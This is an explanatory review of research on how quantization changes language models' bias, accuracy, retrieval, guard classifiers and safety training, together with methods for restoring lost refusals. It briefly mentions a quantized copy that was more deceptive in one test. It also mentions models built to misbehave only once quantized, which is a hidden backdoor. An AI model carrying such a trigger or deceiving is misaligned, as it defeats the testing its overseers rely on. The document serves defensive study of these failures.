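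After correction for multiple tests, totals changed significantly in 11.4% of the comparisons, with increases about as common as decreases. The 8-bit copies had significant changes in about 2% of cases and the 4-bit copies in 9% to 13%, depending on the method. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

### Bias at 3 bits

*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, May 2026) tested three models at five precision levels. Each model answered 12,148 BBQ questions five times at each level, for a total of 911,100 answers. The correct answer to every question was "unknown".

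The researchers selected the questions on which the original model never gave the stereotyped answer in five attempts. For each quantized copy, the table shows the share of these questions on which it gave that answer at least once, and how much its perplexity on ordinary text rose.

| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Perplexity, 4 bits | Perplexity, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
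| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | +10.5% | +83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | +2.8% | +10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | +4.0% | +27.5% |

A question counted as newly biased if the 3-bit copy of Phi gave the stereotyped answer even once, but the copy answered these questions consistently. Across all the questions Phi had previously answered without bias, the copy gave the stereotyped answer 19.5% of the time. Only 21.1% of those questions were affected, so it must have given that answer in about 92% of its attempts at the affected questions.

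Rath and Maliakkal conclude that the copies fall back on stereotypes learned in pre-training, but their averages support a weaker claim. The last row below is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Answer | 16 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 76.4% | 63.1% |
| Stereotyped group | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Other group | 6.1% | 12.7% |

When the 3-bit copies stopped answering "unknown", they chose the two groups almost equally often, as they would if they were guessing. So they mainly became worse at recognising that a question had no answer.

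The paper also argues that standard quality measures miss the damage. This is plausible for Mistral, but Phi's perplexity rose by 83%, which would concern anyone who measured it. According to the abstract, perplexity rises by less than 3% at 4 bits for all three models, but the measured increases range from 2.8% to 10.5%.

In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) also found large changes in bias alongside losses in general ability. With 3-bit AWQ, Llama-3.1-8B's bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 3.8 to 13.0, and its accuracy on exam questions fell from 63.1% to 42.6%. Qwen2.5-14B lost only five points of accuracy, and its bias score stayed at 2.2.

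The choice of measure can reverse the result. Another test compared the probabilities a model assigned to stereotyped sentences and their opposites. The original Llama gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability 73.4% of the time, and the 3-bit copy did so 66.7% of the time. Marcuzzi and colleagues attribute this apparent improvement to the copy assigning lower probabilities to both kinds of sentence.

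### Short tests and open-ended replies

Most of these tests only require the model to choose one answer. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, argues that short tests miss damage that appears when a model writes at length. In one of his prompts, a landlord has late-paying tenants who include students and middle-aged people. The landlord does not ask for a generalisation about either group, but a model may make one anyway.

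On the *QuantiBias* benchmark, Qwen3.6-27B refused about 98% of direct harmful requests and answered about 97% of ambiguous BBQ questions correctly, from 16 bits down to about one bit. But an independent judge model found stereotypes in 23.8% of Qwen3.6-27B's open-ended replies at 4 bits and in about 27% of those from more compressed copies. A smaller judge from the Qwen family found them in 4.2% of replies at 4 bits and 7.8% at one bit.

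Ferrara's results are good evidence that short tests miss stereotypes, but not that quantization causes them. The independent judge's figures cover only 4 bits and below, so they include no comparison with the unquantized model, and they barely rise with further compression. Ferrara himself says that an increase with compression is unproven and that the level of stereotyping measured depends on the judge. In a comparison of five model families, none showed a reliable change between 8 and 2 bits.

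The best evidence for an increase in bias comes from a second set of prompts, where the independent judge found bias in 13.5% of the 4-bit copy's replies and 23.0% of the 2-bit copy's, with about 960 replies from each. But few companies would use a 2-bit copy if they could run a 4-bit one. Reasoning before answering roughly halved the rate of stereotypes for Qwen and made little difference for Gemma, though these figures come from the less reliable judge.

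Tests in other fields also suggest that short-answer tests are not enough to evaluate a quantized model. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), losses at 4 bits reached 23.0% on HealthBench, an open-ended medical test, and were smaller on multiple-choice exams. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports that a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B was more deceptive in one test but still followed instructions well. In Hua's data, bias changed most in free-text replies, increasing in some cases and decreasing in others.

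### Multi-step mathematics

Small errors have more chances to affect the result in a long calculation, as they do in a long answer. If a model's accuracy on each step falls from 99% to 98%, its chance of completing twenty independent steps correctly falls from 82% to 67%.

Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *InfiJanice*, tested seven Llama and Qwen models on school word problems (GSM8K) and on harder competition problems (MATH and AIME). These are some of the scores with 4-bit AWQ:

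| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, copy | MATH, original | MATH, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.0% | 79.5% | 50.7% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.0% | 86.5% | 72.5% | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 81.4% | 79.7% | 63.3% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68.2% | 61.1% | 43.7% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.4% | 27.1% | 24.0% | 8.0% |

The losses were larger on MATH for most models, and largest for the smallest models. The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 69.81%, is relative. With GPTQ, the smallest Qwen model fell from 24.0% to 7.2% on MATH, a drop of 16.7 points. An 8-bit method caused almost no loss on MATH. The AIME results rest on very few problems, though they look even worse. The scores are multiples of 1.11%, which implies 90 problems, so Llama 3.1 8B's drop from 10% to 1.11% means it solved one problem instead of nine.

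The researchers also located the first wrong step in failed solutions. Many failures began with a faulty intermediate calculation that later steps relied on. Training a quantized copy on as few as 332 selected examples restored its accuracy to the original model's level, so quantization had apparently not erased the underlying ability.

### How errors build up inside a model

Errors also accumulate before the model produces its first token. A model is a stack of layers, and each layer adds its result to a running list of numbers. With δₗ for the difference between the copy's list and the original's when they reach layer *l*, the difference after that layer is approximately

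δₗ₊₁ ≈ δₗ + *J*ₗδₗ + *E*ₗ*h*ₗ.

*E*ₗ is the rounding error in the layer's weights, *h*ₗ is the layer's input, and *J*ₗ describes how the layer's result changes when the list changes. Each layer therefore passes on the earlier errors, may amplify them, and adds a new error that grows with the size of its input.

Different quantization methods tend to fail on the same texts. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, quantized four models of 7 to 70 billion weights to 3 and 4 bits and measured the drop in the probability each quantized model assigned to 10,000 web texts. Across 50 pairs of methods, the drops on individual texts had an average correlation of 0.82. Two methods typically shared about 675 of their 1,000 worst texts, compared with about 100 expected by chance.

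On these texts, the running list had unusually small values in the upper layers. The model rescales the list before each layer uses it, and this made the layers' inputs larger for these texts than for others. Restoring the later layers to 16 bits helped only slightly, because their inputs already contained the accumulated errors. Quantization did not affect texts about rare subjects more than others.

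A company could therefore use one copy to find difficult texts and test other copies on them. However, the experiment measured probabilities, not behaviour. Also, in Kaya's refusal tests, AWQ did not always shift a model the same way plain rounding did.

### Long documents

A model that answers from documents has to find the relevant sentence, which becomes harder as the prompt grows. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five models of 7 to 72 billion weights with five quantization methods. The tasks included finding facts hidden in texts of up to 128,000 tokens and checking claims about whole novels.

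Averaged over all tasks, the 8-bit methods lost less than one point. At 4 bits, AWQ lost 1.8 points, GPTQ 2.7 and BNB-nf4 6.9. Losses in the search tasks grew with text length, and the average drop at 4 bits reached 23% at 128,000 tokens. With BNB-nf4, Llama-3.1 70B lost 59% on a multilingual search task, while Qwen2.5 72B improved slightly. The 4-bit losses on that task averaged 2.1% to 4.6% in English but reached 14% in other widely used languages.

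In a separate task, the models wrote short biographies. The original Llama-3.1 70B gave no checkable facts in 29% of its replies, compared with 52% for the BNB-nf4 copy. This copy abstained more often than the original, while the 3-bit copies in the bias test said "unknown" less often, so quantization does not consistently make models more willing to guess.

The appliance company's assistant receives a few short passages, far less than 64,000 tokens. The evidence for prompts of that size is older and less alarming. *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models* (2024) found larger losses above 4,000 tokens, but most models with 4-bit weights still had at most a 2% loss of accuracy. In *The Impact of Quantization on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), 4-bit copies of Mistral and Llama 3 performed much like the originals on one task, but on another they got worse as the number of documents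 grew. These tests scored the final answers, so they do not show whether quantized models make more unsupported claims.

### Quantized retrievers

The embedding model that searches the documents can be quantized too, and small errors in its scores can change the order of the passages. If rounding moves each score by at most ε, the top passage needs a lead of at least 2ε to be certain of staying first. For example, passages with scores of 0.82 and 0.81 could trade places if ε is 0.01.

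*The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues, 2026) shows that the top document in a search normally scores only slightly higher than the next. Training a retriever compares the correct document with only a sample of wrong ones, whereas training a classifier pushes the correct label above every other label. With a small Qwen model, 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of classification results and changed the top document in 33.4% of searches.

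The researchers then tested a complete system on 2,255 questions and 2.68 million passages. They quantized only the model that encodes the questions and left the answering model at full precision. At 4 bits, 24% to 32% of the answers changed, depending on the method, while the share of exactly correct answers fell by at most 1.6 percentage points. Some changes may have affected only the wording, but more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. At 3 bits, the retriever returned almost random passages, and the system did worse than the answering model did without retrieval.

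The percentages come from a single system, so they may not carry over to others. A company can check its own retriever without labelled data by running past questions through both the original and the copy and comparing the top passages.

### Quantized guard models

A guard model is a classifier, so quantization should affect it less than it affects a retriever, but there is little direct evidence. A 4-bit version of Llama Guard 3 1B, made for phones, had a higher F1 score and a lower false-positive rate than the larger original in English and in five of eight other languages. But its developers combined several compression techniques, so the result does not show how rounding the weights alone would affect a guard.

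Quantization could double the number of harmless messages a guard wrongly flags while changing its labels for only one harmless message in 200. This would happen if the guard already wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless messages and quantization caused it to flag another 0.5%. The company would then have to choose the threshold again using the quantized copy's scores.

It could also send borderline messages to the full-precision guard. In Zhou's experiments with ordinary classifiers, rechecking the least certain quarter of inputs recovered 85% to 93% of the lost accuracy, at an estimated 47% of the cost of running everything at full precision. The experiments did not include guard models.

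## Keeping safety training intact through quantization

Quantization rounds a model's weights, which can erase safety training that changed them too little. Suppose the training moves a weight from 0.21 to 0.24, and the permitted values at 4 bits are 0.1 apart. Both numbers round to 0.2, so the 4-bit copy has the weight it would have had without the training. At 8 bits the permitted values are sixteen times closer together, so the two numbers round to 0.2125 and 0.2375 and most of the change survives.

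Even a small change to a weight can alter its rounded value. For example, changing a weight from 0.24 to 0.26 changes its rounded value from 0.2 to 0.3. If the weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, a change of size *u* crosses a boundary with probability *u*/*s*, where *s* is the distance between permitted values. With *s* = 0.1, changing every weight by 0.0001 would alter about one rounded weight in a thousand.

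### Knowledge that came back

The clearest example comes from unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. In a paper for the ICLR 2025 conference, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, made models unlearn news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Unlearning minimises

*L*(forget) + α · *L*(retain),

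where the first term falls as the model gets worse at reproducing the unwanted text, and the second keeps it good at other text. To avoid damaging other abilities, developers make very small updates. Three common unlearning benchmarks use learning rates, which control the size of each update, of at most 0.00001. Meta used a peak of 0.0003 to train Llama 3 8B.

The researchers gave each model the beginning of a passage from the novels and scored how closely its continuation matched the original text. GA and NPO are two ways of making the text less probable, and GDR and KLR are two ways of protecting other knowledge.

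| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Unlearned, GA with GDR | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Unlearned, GA with KLR | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Unlearned, NPO with GDR | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Unlearned, NPO with KLR | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

The last row is a control in which rounding did not help a model that had never learned the novels, so the unlearned models must still have contained the text. Models unlearned with methods that protected other knowledge retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. GPTQ and AWQ did no better than plain rounding on the news articles.

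*QUAIL* (2026) reports that more than 99.9% of weights had the same 4-bit value before and after standard unlearning. The formula above then gives an average change of at most about a thousandth of the distance between permitted values. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found the same failure in Llama-2-7B, again mostly at 4 bits.

Larger updates survive rounding better but do more damage. Zhang and colleagues tried a higher learning rate on only the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted text. For GA with KLR, this lowered the 4-bit score on the novels from 75.6 to 16.4. But the model's score on related material it was supposed to remember also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) instead looks for weights that can move slightly in any direction without bringing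 the knowledge back.

Refusals seem to survive quantization better than unlearning does. The 4-bit copies in Kaya's and Prasad and Pal's experiments kept most of their refusals, whereas the unlearned knowledge returned almost completely. This may be because full post-training changes a model more than a short unlearning run does. If so, the safety training most at risk is a small, late correction, such as one that stops a released model from answering one kind of dangerous question. A developer who issues such a correction should test it on the 4-bit copy as well.

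### Patching a quantized model

One way to restore lost refusals is to train the quantized copy again. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, do this in four steps:

1. The original and the quantized model answer the same prompts. The original's reply counts as preferred and the copy's as rejected, so nobody has to label them.
2. The software estimates how much each weight matters by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss, which measures how strongly the loss responds to that weight.
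3. Direct preference optimization makes the preferred replies more probable, but changes only the highest-scoring weights. The software repeats the selection from time to time during training.
4. The software rounds the changes to the copy's own format and adds them to its weights.

The original Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies to 0.3% of harmful requests. The table shows the results for a 4-bit copy, patched with ordinary conversations that contained no harmful requests:

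| Share of weights open to change | Harmful replies | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |

The researchers describe Q-resafe as changing only the most essential weights, but it had to change 60% of all weights to work well. In another test, ordinary preference training matched Q-resafe's 2.4% rate of harmful replies but took 3.8 GPU hours instead of 1.2. Most of the restored safety therefore comes from the preference training, and selecting weights mainly saves time.

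For AWQ copies, Chen and colleagues used a version of their patch that needs no training. It keeps the important weights at 16 bits and rounds the others to 4 bits. They tested it under several random sampling settings, which make harmful replies more likely. The original Llama model gave harmful replies 18% to 30% of the time, compared with 30% to 42% for the plain AWQ copy and 18% to 31% for the patched copy.

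### Keeping important weights precise

Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, developed this idea further. A weight may have a high score for safety simply because it matters for everything the model does. They therefore subtract its importance for ordinary text:

score(*w*) = *I*(safety) − β · *I*(general)

Each *I* is the average squared gradient over 128 examples, and β sets how much the second term counts. The researchers compute a similar score for fairness, add the two, and keep the 60% of weights with the highest totals at 16 bits. AWQ rounds the rest to 4 bits.

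They tested three models with harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. The table shows the share of replies that a judge model labelled safe.

| Model | Language | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| | Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| | Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Gemma-7B | English | 92.9% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
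| | Korean | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| | Arabic | 57.1% | 56.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | English | 87.1% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
| | Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% |
| | Arabic | 81.4% | 77.6% | 89.1% |

Quantization tended to reduce safety more in languages other than English. With GPTQ, Qwen's share of safe replies fell by 6.8 points in Korean and 9.1 in Arabic but hardly changed in English, so an English-only safety test would have missed the drop.

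The improvements from protection are harder to believe. Rounding fewer weights should make a quantized copy more like its original, yet the protected Llama copy was 57 points safer than the original in Arabic. Something other than protection probably contributed, such as a difference in set-up or in how the judge treated nonsensical replies, which had their own category.

The method also gives up most of the memory savings. With 60% of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4, the average is

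0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight.

A model of 8 billion weights then takes 11.2 GB, compared with 4 GB at 4 bits and 8 GB at 8 bits. The 8-bit methods in the same experiments mostly stayed close to the originals, so a company with 11 GB could use an 8-bit copy instead. Protecting 20% of the weights brings the average down to 6.4 bits per weight. On one set of harmful requests, that version of Llama gave harmful replies 6.7% of the time, compared with 9.0% for plain AWQ, but its accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions was 2.7 points below the original's.

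### Adding safety to the quantizer's objective

Most quantization methods only try to reproduce the original model's numbers. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, add a second aim, which is to keep the copy from drifting back towards the base model, the version before post-training. With *p* for the probabilities each model assigns to the next token, their method minimises

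KL(*p*(aligned) ‖ *p*(copy)) − α · KL(*p*(base) ‖ *p*(copy)).

KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term pulls the copy towards the aligned model, and the second pushes it away from the base model. The second term covers only the 500 tokens on which the aligned and base models differ most. A word such as "Sorry" will be among them if its probability is 80% in the aligned model and 5% in the base model. The method keeps the original weights fixed and adjusts how the software rescales and mixes them before rounding.

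The researchers rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, which is harsher than rounding weights alone. They measured accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety:

| Model | Original | Best earlier method | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

The method adds little time, taking 26 minutes instead of 22 to quantize Llama 2 7B on one processor. Only the gain for Llama 3.1 is large enough to be interesting. Changing α moved that model's score up and down by as much as two points without a clear trend, so the gains of 0.3 and 0.8 points on the other models could be chance. Choosing the safe answer in a multiple-choice test is also different from refusing a harmful request. The sample text came from Wikipedia and contained no refusals, so the method could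 protect refusals only indirectly.

Quantization can also repair damage that happened earlier. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own data may weaken the model's refusals, especially if harmful examples have slipped in. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use the quantization step to restore them. They first train a linear probe for each layer of the original aligned model to separate the activations of harmful and harmless prompts, which takes about ten minutes. Then they quantize the fine-tuned model one layer at a time, choosing the rounding settings with two aims. For harmless prompts, the layer's results should stay the same. For harmful prompts, the settings should minimise

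log(1 + e^−(**w** · **a** + *b*)),

where **a** stands for the quantized activations and **w** and *b* belong to the probe. This moves the activations further to the side that the probe associates with harmful prompts, where the aligned model would refuse.

The researchers tested this on models fine-tuned on general instructions, 10% of which they had replaced with harmful examples:

| Model | Harmful replies, fine-tuned | Harmful replies, repaired | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, repaired |
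|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.2% | 8.7% | 48.3% | 47.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1% | 4.0% | 68.8% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.4% | 5.8% | 74.3% | 72.8% |

The repair took 1.4 GPU hours and 7 GB of memory for the Llama model, compared with 14.5 GPU hours for the fine-tuning itself. It also left fewer harmful replies than the earlier defences in the comparison. But these copies used 8 bits, where rounding does little damage, so the results don't show that the method would work at 4 bits. Pushing activations towards refusal could also easily make a repaired model refuse more harmless requests, and a company would have to check for this separately because accuracy on exam questions doesn't measure it.

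### Rounding the stored attention values

A server can introduce rounding errors even if it runs the original 16-bit weights. For each token in the prompt, every layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer compares a third list, the query, with the stored keys and combines the values according to how well they match:

softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

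*Q*, *K* and *V* contain the queries, keys and values, *d* is the length of each list, and softmax turns the matches into shares that add up to 1. The software stores the keys and values so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. This store, the KV cache, grows with the prompt, and retrieved documents can make it very large, so many operators quantize it.

Xu and colleagues measured how many refusals this costs:

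refusals lost = (requests refused only with the 16-bit cache) / (all requests refused with the 16-bit cache)

The 15.2% for Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache, where perplexity rose by only 3%, comes from this measure. It excludes requests that the model refuses only after quantization, so it can show a loss even when flips in the two directions cancel out, as they did in Kaya's forced-start test of Llama. The 15.2% is therefore an upper limit on Mistral's net loss.

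The effect varied greatly between models. With a 4-bit cache, Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8% of its refusals and Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3%. Gemma-2-9B kept nearly all its refusals down to 3 bits but lost 91.8% at 2 bits. Qwen's failure would be hard to overlook, unlike Mistral's, because its perplexity was already 1,803 times the original at 6 bits. Some of Qwen's lost refusals may have become nonsense instead of useful answers. Adding up to 8,192 tokens of filler text did not consistently increase the losses.

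Even 8 bits can be too few for the cache. In vLLM, a widely used program for running models on servers, Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit floating-point format and 7.1% with another. Xu and colleagues put the larger loss at about 150 times the loss with evenly spaced 8-bit values.

The researchers attribute the differences to where the information about refusal is stored. Each position in a key or value is a channel, and a few channels contain much larger numbers than the rest. If all channels share one scale, these few make the rounding coarser for the others, just as one large weight does for its group. All the numbers in a channel of small values may then be rounded to zero, and if that channel helps the model recognise harmful requests, the model may stop refusing them. A separate scale for each channel would prevent this, but it helps much less if the information is in a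 channel with large numbers, which already uses the full range.

The diagnostic tests which case applies. The researchers first quantize one layer at a time and put at least 50 harmful prompts to the model to find the layer where rounding costs the most refusals. At that layer they compare a shared scale with separate scales, using 20 prompts, and compute

PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales) / (refusals lost with a shared scale).

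A PCR near 1 suggests that finer scales will help, usually one for every 64 channels. A low PCR suggests that keeping the most sensitive layers at 16 bits will help instead. The researchers also count the sensitive layers, because repairing one layer does little if the problem is spread over many. The procedure takes about 35 minutes on one processor.

| Model | Cache | Remedy | Refusals lost before | Refusals lost after | Extra cache memory |
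|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 bits | First two layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 bits | Finer scales | 91.8% | 2.7% | about 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 bits | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 bits | Finer scales | 15.2% | 7.3% | about 3% |

Twenty prompts are often too few. In Gemma's most sensitive layer, rounding eliminated 5.4% of refusals, or about one in 20 prompts, and a ratio based on one lost refusal is unreliable. The researchers recommend 50 prompts for models that lose so few refusals, and more whenever the result is too uncertain to choose a remedy. A correct diagnosis also doesn't guarantee a full repair. Mistral's problem was diagnosed correctly, but about half of the loss remained after the repair.

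*The Channel Geometry of Refusal* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, ICML 2026) suggests that post-training determines whether refusal depends on a few directions in the activations or on many. If this is right, a new version of a model could need a different remedy even if its architecture stays the same.

### Training with rounded weights

Quantization-aware training tries to prevent the loss rather than repair it. The software keeps a precise copy of each weight but computes the model's replies with the rounded value during training. In the opening example, moving the precise weight from 0.21 to 0.24 leaves the rounded weight at 0.2, so the model's replies don't improve and training keeps raising the precise weight. Once it passes 0.25, the rounded weight becomes 0.3 and the model's replies can change. Because a tiny change in the precise weight usually leaves the rounded one the same, the rounding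 step doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Training therefore usually calculates its updates as if there were no rounding.

The evidence is mixed on whether quantization-aware training preserves more safety than quantizing a model after training, and researchers disagree about what that evidence shows. Chen and colleagues conclude that it generally does, provided the training data are harmless. Al Hakim and colleagues cite the same paper, along with an audit of 66 variants by Kharinaev and colleagues, as evidence that quantization-aware training preserves less.

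Chen reports that 4-bit copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat made with two quantization-aware methods gave harmful replies to 16.9% and 42.3% of requests, compared with 0.3% for the original model. The rate for a copy fine-tuned after quantization was 18.5%. The 8-bit versions were almost as bad, at 15.1%, 41.7% and 17.1% respectively. Since 8-bit rounding is much finer, most of the damage probably came from the additional training, which used ordinary, harmless conversations. Quantization-aware training can make refusals survive rounding only if its examples include refusals.

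OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, are closer to that ideal because they were trained to refuse with most of their weights rounded to about 4 bits. People can download the same weights that were tested, but a server may still quantize the KV cache. A company that fine-tunes the model at higher precision has to round the weights again and repeat the safety test. Testing the exact copy in use also guards against deliberate misuse, since experiments cited by Chen and colleagues show that a model can be built so that it misbehaves only once it is quantized.
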